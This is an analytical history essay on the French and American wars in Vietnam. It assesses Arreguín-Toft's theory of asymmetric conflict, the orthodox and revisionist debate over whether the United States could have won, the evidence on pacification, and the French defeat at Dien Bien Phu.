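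If both sides use the same approach, the strong side can use its power directly and should win quickly. Guerrillas facing a direct attack can avoid most of that power and prolong the war, though they cannot protect their farms and families while they do so. Arreguín-Toft accepts Mack's account of how great powers then give up, but thinks it applies only when the strategies have made the war last longer than the strong side's public was led to expect. He also expects the strong side to lose when it uses barbarism against a direct defence, such as bombing a country that has an army and air defences, because bombing takes time and tends to harden resistance.

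He expects guerrillas to lose when they face barbarism, because it can destroy the population and refuges they depend on. He does not recommend it. He argues that barbarism may win the war but makes the territory very hard to govern afterwards.

To test the theory, he studied 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's score to allow for its other commitments. He included only wars in which the stronger side's score was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States and its allies had a score about 53 times North Vietnam's.

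Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' strategies matched. When the strategies were opposed, weak sides won 63 percent, counting stalemates as wins for them. Wars with opposed strategies also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69 for the others. Their share rose from 6 percent of wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950, and weak sides won more often over the same period. Arreguín-Toft attributes this to imitation. After 1945 the great powers trained for fast, mechanised war in Europe, while rebels in Asia and Africa copied Mao.

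The difference in win rates is too large to be due to chance, but the theory accounts for fewer than a third of the cases in which a much stronger side failed. The appendix codes only 22 of the wars as opposed, and weak sides won 14 of them. Weak sides also won or held out in 35 wars coded as matching, including Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

### How he reads Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war into four contests, which mostly went on at the same time.

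| Contest | American approach | Communist approach | Winner, in his judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct | Hanoi |
| Battles between large units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy operations against guerrillas | Direct | Indirect | Viet Cong |
| Forced resettlement and the Phoenix programme | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

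Phoenix was an American-backed effort to identify the Viet Cong's political organisers and capture or kill them. He thinks it did great damage to them, while forced resettlement mostly turned villagers against the government. He also thinks Hanoi benefited from having one force trained for regular battle and another for guerrilla war. When the large battles went badly in 1965 and 1966, it could shift more effort to the guerrillas. The US Army had trained for a war in Europe and found it much harder to change.

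By his account, the Americans had beaten the communists militarily by 1969, but it had taken so long that the public had turned against the war. A better strategy might also have been too slow. US Marines who lived in villages and trained local militia had some success, but their method would have taken years to spread across the country.

All four contests fit the theory, but that result depends heavily on his own judgement. He counts a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker goes on accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments have cast serious doubt on whether the bombing works. A campaign that looked successful would not meet this test, so the bombing of the North counts as the wrong strategy partly because it was failing. He also suggests that Phoenix may have provoked the Tet Offensive, but the programme took shape only in the second half of 1967, when Hanoi was already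 planning the attack.

Arreguín-Toft's statistics and case study differ on Vietnam. He writes that he coded the American war as opposed because the contest between search-and-destroy operations and guerrillas decided it. But his appendix codes both the American and French wars as matching, and his 63 percent figure is consistent only with the appendix. Coded that way, the two wars count as evidence against his theory. If both were coded as opposed, weak sides would have won 16 of 24 opposed wars, or 67 percent, so correcting the codes would help his theory slightly.

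### Whether the weaker side really chooses

The main objection is that combatants don't choose their strategies at random. Arreguín-Toft himself says that guerrillas need a supportive population and a refuge, such as forest, mountains or a friendly neighbour's territory. A movement with both has better prospects than one with neither, however it fights. The wars he classes as opposed may therefore be the ones in which the weaker side was already stronger than its population and troop numbers suggest.

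He partly anticipates this. Weak sides that received no outside support were still three times as likely to win if the two sides' strategies were opposed. But this accounts only for help from abroad, not for support among the population, which is much harder to measure. He also points out that a country can have both refuge and support and still decline to fight as guerrillas. France had both in 1870, after Prussia destroyed its main armies, but surrendered to save Paris. This shows that France had a choice, but it also suggests that those who choose guerrilla war are often willing to lose more. If so, that willingness may explain both the strategy and the victory.

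The 63 percent win rate could also understate how much guerrilla strategy helps the sides that use it, if those sides tend to be the ones in the worst position. Giap said that the Viet Minh turned to guerrilla war because they were too weak for anything else, and Hanoi devoted more effort to it after losing large battles.

Strong sides also choose their strategies, and Arreguín-Toft's coding makes that choice hard to separate from the result of the war. If the strategies changed during a war, he classified it by the last pair. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British began with a direct attack and ended by putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, so he counts it as a matching war that the strong side won. If Britain had given up before changing its methods, he would have counted it as an opposed war that the strong side lost. Whether a government persists long enough to change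 its strategy may depend on how much it cares about winning, which was Mack's explanation.

Comparing battles within Vietnam avoids some of these problems, because the same movement fought the same enemies in different ways. Its regular units usually lost very heavily when they attacked in the open, as at Vinh Yen in 1951 and during Tet in 1968, but they survived and rebuilt when they dispersed or withdrew. The communists' popular support and will to win can hardly have changed as quickly as their results did, so this is better evidence that strategy mattered than the comparison of 197 wars. But it mainly shows how they avoided defeat. Both wars ended with direct attacks by large regular communist armies, which a weak side should avoid according to Arreguín-Toft's theory, though by then the communists were far less outgunned.

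## Whether America could have won: orthodox and revisionist historians

Because regular armies fought the final campaign, some revisionist historians conclude that the Americans had already beaten the insurgency and could have saved South Vietnam. Most of the major American textbooks take the orthodox view that South Vietnam was too weak politically for any outside army to rescue. Michael Kort, a revisionist, surveys both schools in *The Vietnam War in History* and admits that his own has the harder task. Both have to explain the defeat, but revisionists also have to argue that a different policy would have led to victory, which nobody can prove.

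### The orthodox case

Orthodox historians begin their argument with nationalism. Victory over the French had given Ho Chi Minh a standing that no non-communist politician could match. The government in Saigon depended on American money and protected a social order that many peasants wanted to change. American troops could not make villagers see that government as their own by killing insurgents. In *America's Longest War*, one of the most widely assigned textbooks, George Herring writes that the effort to keep South Vietnam independent "probably was doomed from the start". He thinks the country could not have become stable without revolutionary change.

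John Prados, who called his history of the war *The History of an Unwinnable War*, gives an early example of Saigon's weakness in *The Conundrum of Pacification* (2024). In late 1954 a CIA officer in a provincial capital in the Mekong Delta asked South Vietnam's deputy defence minister how far the government's control extended. The deputy minister replied that it reached to where they were standing, and would go back to Saigon when they did. Diem then extended his authority, and by the end of 1957 his government had arrested an estimated 65,000 people and reduced the communists in the South to a small core. Orthodox historians see this repression as one of the causes of the revolt that followed.

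In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall argues that Johnson and his advisers doubted in 1964 and early 1965 that Saigon could survive, and that they could have negotiated a way out with the support of important allies and senators. They escalated anyway, largely to protect their country's credibility and their own. On this account, the Americans' main mistake was to enter a war they already had good reason to think they would lose.

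Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had managed the escalation, accepted much of this in his 1995 memoir. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong" and had underestimated the nationalism of Ho's movement. Historians of both schools thought he was still making excuses.

### The revisionist case

Revisionists deny that the communists were the only nationalists who could have succeeded. Ho had worked for years as an agent of the Comintern, the Moscow-run organisation of communist parties, and his movement killed many of its non-communist rivals in 1945 and 1946. Kort takes the killings as evidence that the party considered those rivals a serious threat. He may be right, but the killings also left Diem with fewer experienced allies when he tried to build a state a decade later.

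Mark Moyar's *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), the best-known case for Diem, describes him as an able leader whose forces were beating the insurgents until Washington helped remove him. In May 1963 Buddhist demonstrators died when government forces broke up a protest in Hue, and in August Diem's special forces raided pagodas across the country. American officials then told South Vietnamese generals that they would not oppose a coup, and the new ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, encouraged it. The generals seized power on 1 November. Moyar argues that the United States destroyed a government that could have won, leaving Johnson to choose between defeat and sending an American army.

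Other revisionists think the war was still winnable after 1965 and blame the way the Americans fought it. They agree most that gradual escalation was a mistake. McNamara and his colleagues expected that increasing the pressure in small steps would eventually convince Hanoi that the South was not worth the cost. Cyrus Vance, then a senior defence official, later explained that this approach had worked in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and that they had expected it to work in Vietnam too. The historian H. R. McMaster points out that Hanoi treated the first air raids as acts of war and sent whole divisions south. Washington then had to commit its own ground troops, which gradual pressure was supposed to prevent. This is a convincing criticism of the policy, but it does not show that a sudden, much heavier attack would have made Hanoi give up.

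Revisionists disagree about what the army should have done on the ground. Colonel Harry Summers argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that it wore itself out chasing guerrillas, a secondary force, when it should have concentrated on North Vietnam. Andrew Krepinevich, another army officer, argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that it spent too much effort on big battles and too little on protecting villagers. Lewis Sorley argued in *A Better War* (1999) that the Americans found the right method, but late. In Sorley's account, General Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968, gave up search-and-destroy operations for "clear and hold", which meant driving communist forces out of an area and staying to protect the people there. Sorley thinks this had won the war by 1970, and that Congress later forfeited the victory by cutting aid.

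Kort does not think the disagreement matters much, because a war can have more than one winning strategy, as the Second World War did for the Allies. That is true in general, but the strategies proposed for Vietnam partly addressed different threats. Summers's plan would have used American troops to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, at some risk of war with China, and left the villages to the South Vietnamese. Krepinevich's plan would have protected villages but left fewer troops to stop North Vietnam's regular army.

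Krepinevich's model was the Marines' village programme, which put 13 marines and 34 local militiamen together in each Combined Action Platoon. Gregory Daddis, a historian and former army officer, examines the idea in a chapter of *Battlefields* (2024), part of the *Cambridge History of the Vietnam War*. By the start of 1967 there were only 57 platoons. The head of the Marine Corps estimated in late 1966 that securing the whole country would take as many as 750,000 troops, almost twice the number of Americans then in Vietnam. The marines suffered two and a half times as many casualties as the militiamen, and communist forces overran many of the platoons during Tet. The programme could make a village safer, but the marines usually could not leave without putting it at risk again.

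### What the two schools disagree about

Some of these disputes concern what happened or would have happened, and others concern what was worth fighting for.

| Dispute | Usual orthodox answer | Usual revisionist answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: how the insurgency began | As a southern revolt against Diem, which Hanoi came to direct | With a decision by the party leadership in Hanoi in 1959 |
| Fact: whether Saigon could have won enough support to survive | No, because it defended an unjust social order and relied on foreigners | Yes, and it was doing so before the 1963 coup and again after Tet |
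| Fact: whether another strategy would have worked | No | Yes, though they disagree about which one |
| Fact: what a communist victory in 1965 would have led to | Little of importance outside Indochina | More communist victories in Southeast Asia and less trust in American promises |
| Value: whether containing communism in Vietnam justified a war | No | Yes |
| Value: what price a win would have been worth | Less than the lives and destruction it would have cost | A high one, though a better strategy would have lowered it |

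The schools have moved closer on the first dispute. In 1967 two American historians, George Kahin and John Lewis, wrote that southerners had revolted in defiance of Hanoi's instructions. Most orthodox historians now accept William Duiker's view that the revolt had real southern causes but that the North organised and directed it. The sequence of events in Ca Mau, the province farthest from Hanoi, fits this view. In April 1959, a month before Hanoi approved the creation of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the CIA reported that insurgents had nearly complete control of whole districts there.

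The dispute over neighbouring countries is harder to settle. Besides South Vietnam, only Laos and Cambodia fell to communist forces in 1975, but Moyar replies that Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia had grown much stronger in the ten years since the Americans intervened. Refuting him would require showing what would have happened without the intervention. Kort also cites many governments that supported the American effort in 1965, including Britain and West Germany, while Logevall stresses how many allies had doubts. Both can be right, since a government can publicly support an ally while privately advising it to withdraw.

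Calling the war "winnable" or "unwinnable" also involves a judgement about how much force was acceptable. The United States was physically able to send a much larger army and invade North Vietnam. When orthodox historians call the war unwinnable, they usually mean that no amount of force Americans would or should have accepted could have produced a South Vietnam able to survive on its own. A historian could therefore agree with Summers that his strategy would have worked and still think the war wrong. In his essay *When Narratives Clash*, Louis Cooper, who considers the war unwinnable, lists the question of whether the Americans could have won separately from whether the war was just and whether it was necessary.

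Kort counts Michael Lind as a revisionist because his *Vietnam: The Necessary War* (1999) defends the decision to fight. Lind thought that abandoning South Vietnam in 1965 would have encouraged the Soviet Union and China and shaken American alliances. But he also thought the United States was right to give up after 1968, because the losses were undermining public support for the rest of the Cold War.

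Several historians of South Vietnam do not fit either school well. Philip Catton's *Diem's Final Failure* (2002) and Edward Miller's *Misalliance* (2013) take Diem seriously as a nationalist with his own plans for modernising the country, and show how those plans put him at odds with the Americans and many South Vietnamese. Daddis disagrees with the usual orthodox criticism of Westmoreland and argues that he understood the political side of the war and never relied on attrition alone. In 1966 Hanoi sent at least 48,400 soldiers into the South, so Westmoreland could not devote his whole army to the villages. But Daddis also rejects the revisionist claim that America missed chances to win, because he doubts that any foreign army could have made up for the lack of a working local government.

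### Whether Diem's government was recovering

Moyar's case against the coup is strongest if Diem was winning when the generals removed him. The main evidence concerns the Strategic Hamlet Program, which began in early 1962 with American and British encouragement. The government tried to separate peasants from the guerrillas by fortifying villages and moving many people into new ones. An earlier resettlement scheme had failed, housing fewer than 50,000 people, a tenth of the number planned. The new programme was far larger and produced roughly 12,000 hamlets.

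Prados notes that the hamlets worried Hanoi. Guerrillas had to gather in larger groups to attack a defended one, and this gave the South Vietnamese army a chance to catch them. But many hamlets had only a bamboo fence and no radio to call for help. In the showcase area north of Saigon, the government had set up only four of 14 planned hamlets after six months, and the first was already falling apart.

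The programme had stalled across the country by the summer of 1963, several months before the coup. Thomas Ahern, who wrote the CIA's official history of pacification, found that the six counterinsurgency programmes the agency had backed under Diem had peaked by late 1962 and then stopped making progress. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kinds of statistics McNamara trusted to argue that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it did not happen again. By December he had admitted that the bureau was right about the trend.

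Statistics from this period need careful handling. According to *The War in Numbers*, McNamara and General Paul Harkins, then the American commander in Vietnam, had pressed their subordinates to report progress. The officers who wrote the encouraging reports of 1962 and early 1963 knew what their superiors wanted to hear. McNamara stopped pressing them in December 1963, just after the coup. Some of the sudden decline recorded after Diem's death may therefore have happened earlier, when officers did not feel able to report it. The new rulers also had an interest in blaming Diem.

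The decline after the coup was still real. The new government largely abandoned the strategic hamlets, and Diem's successors were too busy defending themselves against other generals to replace the programme with anything effective. Diem's government seems to have recovered ground in 1962 but stopped gaining by mid-1963, so Moyar is more convincing about the damage the coup did than about how well Diem was doing. Diem's government was not necessarily about to fall, and he might have found a way to restart the programme. But he would have had to do so with American support in doubt and during a conflict with the Buddhists that he had done much to aggravate.

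### Whether pacification had won by 1970

Sorley's argument depends on pacification, and the usual evidence for it is the hamlet ratings. In October 1966, McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to judge control of the countryside than the opinions of local officials. CIA staff and colleagues from the American aid agency sketched a grading system overnight. From January 1967, the Hamlet Evaluation System scored each hamlet on its security, public services and economy. An A meant that the government had essentially eliminated the Viet Cong there and provided services such as schools and health care. "VC" meant that the Viet Cong were in full control.

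The counts below come from *The War in Numbers*, and the percentages are shares of the hamlets that received a rating.

| Rating | January 1968 | Early 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| A: government firmly in control and working well | 239 (2%) | 440 (4%) |
| B and C: reasonably secure, perhaps with some Viet Cong presence | 5,092 (43%) | 8,734 (77%) |
| D: significant Viet Cong presence at night | 2,239 (19%) | 1,471 (13%) |
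| E: Viet Cong dominant at night | 438 (4%) | 96 (1%) |
| VC: Viet Cong in full control | 3,838 (32%) | 599 (5%) |
| **A to C together** | **5,331 (45%)** | **9,174 (81%)** |

The share of hamlets rated A to C fell to 40 percent in May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, then rose to 60 percent by January 1969 and 81 percent a year later. Revisionists cite this rise as proof that Saigon was winning the villages. Their opponents can reply that under 4 percent of hamlets in the same table earned an A. Both results followed from the policy of the time, which officials called "fast and thin" pacification. It gave priority to establishing at least superficial government control in as many hamlets as possible over strengthening control where it already existed.

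The official figures for people looked even better than those for hamlets. The share living under an A, B or C rating rose from 62 percent in January 1968 to 90 percent in early 1970. But the second figure includes people in cities, so it exaggerates the improvement in the countryside. Also, some communist-held hamlets had lost almost all their residents, mainly because they had fled American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling.

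The hamlet ratings were too high. American and South Vietnamese officers could influence the scores for their own areas, and good scores helped their careers. Saigon also had no officials in some places that the Viet Cong fully controlled, and the count might omit these places because Saigon didn't recognise them as hamlets. The Americans added hundreds of missing hamlets in 1967, but in January 1969 another 1,668 were listed without a proper rating.

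Inflated ratings alone are unlikely to explain the rise. If officers exaggerated by the same amount every year, the ratings would be too high, but the trend would still be roughly right. Even if a quarter of the hamlets rated A to C in early 1970 did not deserve it, and every rating in January 1968 was accurate, the share would still have risen from 45 to 61 percent. Moïse considers these ratings probably more realistic than the American counts of enemy bodies or estimates of communist strength.

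The communists' own accounts also support the trend. In *US Military Strategy in the Nixon Era* (2024), Daddis quotes Hanoi's admission that its "liberated areas shrank" after Tet, and a party official who remembered 1969 as the worst year they faced. These accounts are better evidence than the ratings because the party had no reason to make American pacification look successful.

It is less clear that Abrams deserves the credit. Daddis finds that Abrams changed Westmoreland's strategy only slightly. Search-and-destroy operations continued, and pacification relied as heavily on firepower as before. Daddis gives an estimate that the Viet Cong lost about 80 percent of their fighting force in the Tet battles, so any commander who took over in mid-1968 would have faced a much weaker enemy in the villages. Sorley's version has still been influential. When Daddis served in Iraq in 2009, Sorley's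 book was the only history of the Vietnam War he found on other officers' shelves, according to ISSF's *Roundtable XX 13*, a discussion of Daddis's later work.

The ratings could not show whether villagers would support Saigon if the soldiers left. *Reviewing*, a Strategy Bridge article on Robert Thompson's study of pacification in the coastal province of Phu Yen, notes that the Americans and South Vietnamese never properly worked out the difference between controlling people and having their allegiance. A family might stop paying taxes to the Viet Cong because the tax collector was dead, without becoming any more willing to send a son to fight for the government. American generals disagreed about the results. One thought pacification was really working by 1970, while another called the campaign against the Viet Cong's political organisers "somewhat disappointing".

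North Vietnam's regular army was a separate problem from the insurgency. More than 100,000 troops came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in 1970 alone, and Hanoi could feed and arm large units from bases across the border even where it had lost the villages. Pacification slowed in 1970 and 1971, and the 1972 invasion reversed some of the gains. By early 1970 Saigon had the upper hand over the insurgents in most of the countryside, but contrary to Sorley's claim, it had not won the war, because its army still had to be able to stop North Vietnam's after the Americans left. In a 1974 survey of more than 170 American army generals, a quarter doubted that South Vietnam's army would survive a "firm push".

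## Dien Bien Phu: how a French fortress came to be outgunned

At Dien Bien Phu, the last great battle of the French war, the Viet Minh had more firepower on the ground than the French, although most explanations of the French and American defeats start from the losing side's advantage in firepower. The Viet Minh had four or five times as many soldiers in the valley as the French, and about five times as many field guns. Across Indochina, however, France and its local allies had the larger army. Two months after winning the battle, Giap estimated that they had about 470,000 soldiers and he had about 300,000, according to *China and the French Indochina War* (2024).

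### Why Navarre chose the valley

General Henri Navarre took command in May 1953. His government wanted an "honourable" way out of the war and asked him to put it in a stronger position to negotiate. Goscha's *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ* (2024) describes Navarre's two-year plan. In the first year, he would avoid large battles in the northern mountains, secure the Red River Delta and attack a communist-held stretch of the central coast in Operation Atlante. In the second, he would go north and destroy Giap's main divisions.

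The plan did not say what Navarre would do if Giap moved into Laos first, as he had in the spring of 1953. Navarre asked Paris in July whether he had to defend Laos and waited months for a clear answer. According to *The Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, a US Army War College paper (Shull, 1999), the government released him from defending northern Laos on 4 December. By then his troops had been in the valley for two weeks.

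The French went to Dien Bien Phu because Giap's divisions were marching on Lai Chau, the capital of a small French-backed Tai territory in the far northwest. Lai Chau was close to China and hard to supply by air. Dien Bien Phu, near the Laotian border, had an airstrip and lay in the region's largest valley. French paratroopers landed there on 20 November. Shull lists other aims, such as raiding Viet Minh supply lines, disrupting the rice harvest and the opium trade, and keeping the support of the Tai.

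Most of these aims required the garrison to operate in the surrounding country. Within a month, almost three Viet Minh divisions had arrived and confined the garrison to the valley. Navarre still welcomed a battle because he expected Giap to attack the camp and lose his best troops to French guns and aircraft. On 3 December he told Paris that he would fight there, although he knew he would get no more troops from France.

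Navarre's confidence came largely from Na San, another mountain village. His predecessor, General Raoul Salan, had fortified it in late 1952 with 12,000 troops, 5,000 mines and a longer airstrip. Giap attacked on 30 November, ran into barbed wire, machine guns and bombers, and gave up within days. In August 1953 the French flew the garrison out safely. This suggested to Navarre that an airhead, a base supplied only by air, could survive deep in enemy territory, kill many attackers and then be evacuated.

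But the Viet Minh could not close the runway at Na San, so the battle had not tested a base supplied by air against heavy artillery. Fandom's *Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, a volunteer-written wiki entry, adds that the French held most of the high ground at Na San. At Dien Bien Phu they occupied the valley floor, and the Viet Minh took the hills. Na San had also failed to protect Laos, because Giap marched around it. He did the same in early 1954, when he sent a division past Dien Bien Phu into northern Laos and brought it back in time for the siege.

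The Viet Minh studied Na San too. UQAM's *Điện Biên Phủ, Battle Preparation and Context* reports that they formed a regiment of 105 mm guns and their first battalion of 37 mm anti-aircraft guns in 1953. Their intelligence officers later went back to the abandoned camp to examine its defences.

### Three French assumptions

Navarre's decision to fight depended on three beliefs about what each side could do in the mountains:

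- The Viet Minh could not bring many heavy guns to the valley, and French artillery would destroy any that opened fire.
- They could not supply a large force there for long, especially under French bombing. Navarre expected to face a single division.
- French aircraft could keep the garrison supplied for as long as the battle lasted.

Trucks brought the Viet Minh's guns from the Chinese border to Tuan Giao, a road junction about 50 miles from the battlefield. Technicians there took the guns apart, porters and animals hauled the pieces into the hills, and specialists put them back together. *Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes Navarre as writing that the Viet Minh dug in each gun separately, in a shellproof shelter with an opening to fire through. French observers and pilots could rarely find them. The French guns had much less protection. Colonel Charles Piroth,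 who commanded them, was so sure he could silence the enemy's guns within a few rounds that he refused to shelter his own.

The sources differ on what Navarre knew. Shull writes that Navarre's intelligence staff assured him the Viet Minh could not bring in much artillery, while UQAM says French intelligence had reported guns on the way. The two accounts may describe different months. By early January, Navarre conceded he could not guarantee victory if the guns arrived.

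The second assumption failed because the Viet Minh mobilised so many people. Goscha counts 261,453 porters, at least half of them women, along with about 600 trucks and 21,000 bicycles, which were loaded with rice and pushed. UQAM's *Điện Biên Phủ, Battle of (13 March–7 May 1954)* gives only 128 trucks. When French bombs cut a road, thousands of workers repaired it or built a way round. The bombers destroyed 32 trucks, fewer than the 43 that overturned on the bad roads. Bombing was much more dangerous for people on foot. One raid killed 90 porters within minutes, and dozens of civilian teams deserted.

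Food was as hard to find as transport. The Viet Minh obtained about 25,000 tons of rice by purchase, persuasion and force. China supplied 1,870 tons of the total, or about 7 percent. The rice was needed in and around a region where the Viet Minh's own campaigns had helped cause famine the previous year.

The French needed about 150 tons of supplies a day. After they lost the use of the runway, everything had to come by parachute, and Shull estimates that the garrison received about 100 tons a day in good weather. From 27 March, anti-aircraft fire forced the transport planes to drop their loads from 6,500 feet instead of 2,500. About a fifth of the supplies fell among the Viet Minh. If the 100 tons was what remained after these losses, the planes were dropping about 125 tons a day, which would have been too little even if every load had reached the garrison. France had only 75 to 100 transport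 planes for the job, plus some contract aircraft.

The camp was short of building material before the siege began. Bernard Fall, a political scientist and journalist who wrote a classic history of the battle, estimated that it lacked about 30,000 tons of material for proper fortifications, equal to the garrison's entire supply needs for 200 days. The French built shelters with wood from the village and nearby forest, and later with steel plates from the runway, but many still collapsed under shellfire.

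Navarre's assumptions were more reasonable in late 1953 than they look now, since the Viet Minh had never supplied or fought a battle of this kind. Giap planned to attack on 25 January 1954. According to UQAM's *Điện Biên Phủ, Cancellation of First Attack*, he called it off because some of his guns had not arrived, the French defences had grown stronger, and one of his artillery commanders had admitted that he did not know how to use his cannon. An attack that month might have failed like the one on Na San.

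The French gained much less from the delay. UQAM argues that by mid-January it was too late to withdraw without risking a disaster. Goscha thinks Navarre could still have flown the garrison out in late December but stayed because he wanted the battle. He thinks Navarre lost it by going ahead with Atlante in January, which used troops that might have saved Dien Bien Phu. Giap, meanwhile, had committed more than half of his regular army to the valley. When Navarre took over, at least 100,000 of France's troops in Indochina were tied to guarding towns, bases and local areas, so France's total numbers were of little help at Dien Bien Phu.

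### Men, guns and shells

Counts of the garrison vary partly because some include labourers. A French log for 25 January, which Theatrum Belli's *Diên Biên Phu* reproduces, lists about 10,800 soldiers (including 4,400 Europeans and 3,600 Vietnamese) and 2,400 Vietnamese prisoners whom the French used as porters, for a total of 13,200 men. The gun counts below come from Military History Online's *Dien Bien Phu*.

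| | French garrison | Viet Minh |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in March | 10,800 to 12,000 | About 50,000 |
| Field guns and howitzers | 28 | 140 |
| Heavy mortars | 30 | 50 |
| Tanks | 10 | None |
| Artillery shells | 5.5 to 7 standard allotments per howitzer in January | Over 60,000 delivered by China during the siege |
| Main transport | 75 to 100 cargo planes | Trucks, bicycles and porters |

The Viet Minh also had 70 to 80 recoilless guns, which are light enough for soldiers to carry into position, 36 anti-aircraft guns and 12 rocket launchers. Other sources give different totals. Chemins de mémoire's *Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, on a French government history site, puts the Viet Minh force at 70,000 men and more than 100 guns. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, cites Fall's figure of at least 200 guns larger than 57 mm. Much of the difference probably comes from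 which smaller weapons each count includes.

By all these counts, the Viet Minh had a large advantage in artillery, and their supply of shells increased it. If all 60,000 of the Chinese shells reached the valley, the Viet Minh could fire more than a thousand a day throughout the siege. The French had to fly in every shell, along with food, medicine and reinforcements. Several of their counterattacks failed because the troops ran out of ammunition.

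Only the French had aircraft, but these could not make up for being outgunned. Pilots could not find most of the Viet Minh guns, cloud often hid the valley, and the planes were under fire. Artillery caused about 75 percent of French Union losses and 86 percent of Viet Minh wounds, so the French guns did great damage to infantry in the open even though they could not silence Giap's artillery.

### China's part in the victory

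When Ho asked for help in January 1950, Stalin referred him to the Chinese, who agreed because they wanted to support an Asian revolution and keep hostile forces away from their southern border. Between April and September, China sent more than 14,000 guns, 1,700 machine guns and about 150 artillery pieces. It also trained Viet Minh troops in the neighbouring Chinese province of Yunnan. In August, a military advisory group of 79 experienced officers arrived under General Wei Guoqing, and some went to the headquarters of Vietnamese divisions, regiments and battalions.

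Another Chinese general, Chen Geng, planned the attack on the French border posts around Cao Bang that autumn. By Chinese count, the attack destroyed seven French battalions, nearly 3,000 men. The French abandoned the border, and the Viet Minh could now bring supplies and troops across it much more freely. Beijing also approved the delta offensives of 1951, but they failed. In July 1952 it refused a Vietnamese request for Chinese troops.

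The end of the Korean War in July 1953 let China send more aid. During the siege it delivered over 200 trucks, more than 100 artillery pieces and 3,000 small arms, and returned four Vietnamese anti-aircraft battalions it had been training. It also sent engineers who had fought in Korea to advise on trenches and tunnels. In April, Beijing told its advisers, "Do not save artillery shells."

Historians disagree more about how far the advisers directed the campaign. *China and the French Indochina War*, which draws heavily on Chinese records, says that in August 1953 the Vietnamese leaders, on Giap's initiative, decided to shift the main effort back to the Red River Delta. Beijing objected in two urgent messages, Ho supported the Chinese advice, and the leaders made the northwest their priority again. Goscha portrays the Vietnamese as more independent, preparing to fight in the mountains while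 still probing the delta, until a division lost more than 1,000 men there in a battle that ended on 7 November. Both accounts can be true, but they give different reasons for the march that drew Navarre to Dien Bien Phu.

Accounts also differ on who planned the attack on the fortress. In 1993 the state newspaper China Daily credited the mass attack to Wei, according to The Independent's *Chinese claim* (1993). UQAM's account credits Giap with the crucial decision, in January 1954, to postpone the attack when his Chinese advisers and some of his own staff wanted to launch it at once. Wei then agreed. China and Vietnam each have a reason to claim the credit, so the evidence for China's deliveries and training is stronger than the evidence for who had which idea. Giap could hardly have besieged the camp without Chinese guns and training, but by UQAM's account he also had to resist Chinese advice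 to use the guns too early.

### The siege

The Viet Minh bombarded the camp on 13 March and then sent infantry against the northern strongpoints. Within a few days they had taken two of them, Béatrice and Gabrielle. Piroth killed himself on 15 March, after his guns had failed to silence the enemy's. Shells hit the runway from the start and made it largely unusable by 17 March. The last flight to evacuate wounded men left on 26 March.

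Many Viet Minh soldiers had died in these first attacks. For the rest of March, soldiers and labourers dug trenches towards the remaining French positions so that the infantry would have less open ground to cross. The Viet Minh began a second assault on 30 March and took some positions, but a French counterattack drove them back, with heavy losses on both sides. Giap stopped the assault on 6 April and called for new recruits. On 11 April the French recaptured part of Eliane, one of the strongpoints protecting the centre.

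That success badly shook Viet Minh morale. On 29 April Giap warned his political officers about "rightist" thinking, the party's term for fear, exhaustion and reluctance to attack. The party held three days of study sessions to get the men fighting again.

The garrison was in worse condition. By mid-April it held less than a square mile, and heavy rain was filling the trenches. During the siege 4,291 men parachuted in, but these reinforcements seldom replaced a day's losses. By 22 April the Viet Minh had destroyed all the French trucks, so soldiers had to drag supplies across the position by hand. Shull, drawing on Fall, also reports that 3,000 to 4,000 men stopped fighting and hid in the riverbanks but still consumed supplies. On 28 April only 3,250 infantrymen were fit for action.

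The Viet Minh attacked in force again on 1 May. They now had Soviet-designed Katyusha rocket launchers, which China had supplied shortly before the final assault. They took the remaining positions one by one, and the garrison surrendered on the afternoon of 7 May, after 56 days. The Geneva conference began discussing Indochina the next day.

### The air strike that Washington did not make

France's best remaining hope had been the American air force. American pilots were already flying some of the supply missions. Under a plan called Operation Vautour ("Vulture"), American bombers from the Philippines would also attack the Viet Minh around the camp. The plan's main American supporter was Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

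Radford could not persuade the other service chiefs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, strongly opposed intervention and thought it would take at least twelve American divisions to change the outcome of the war. On 1 April President Dwight Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the disagreement among the chiefs troubled him, but that the decision belonged to "statesmen", according to a history excerpted on the blog Far Outliers (2025).

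John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted a coalition first. At a meeting on 2 April, according to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he contrasted this with what he took to be Radford's wish for an immediate strike. Radford replied that he had thought of the strike mainly as help for Dien Bien Phu. The next day the two men met congressional leaders. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the leaders would support intervention only if Britain and other allies took part and France agreed to speed up independence for Indochina and stay in the war.

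Navarre asked for a strike on 4 April, but Britain would not join, and Eisenhower refused to act without allies. Another record from the Office of the Historian shows that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how China would react. The US Army studied using nuclear weapons. Ridgway had the studies shelved, and Eisenhower decided against nuclear strikes, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu*.

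Historians still disagree about whether Eisenhower was ever willing to intervene. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu*, some scholars think the administration was bluffing to make China reduce its support and to gain leverage at Geneva, while others think Eisenhower was fully prepared to act. He and Dulles left little evidence of which outcome they wanted. Either way, the conditions for intervention were almost impossible to meet while the garrison could still hold out.

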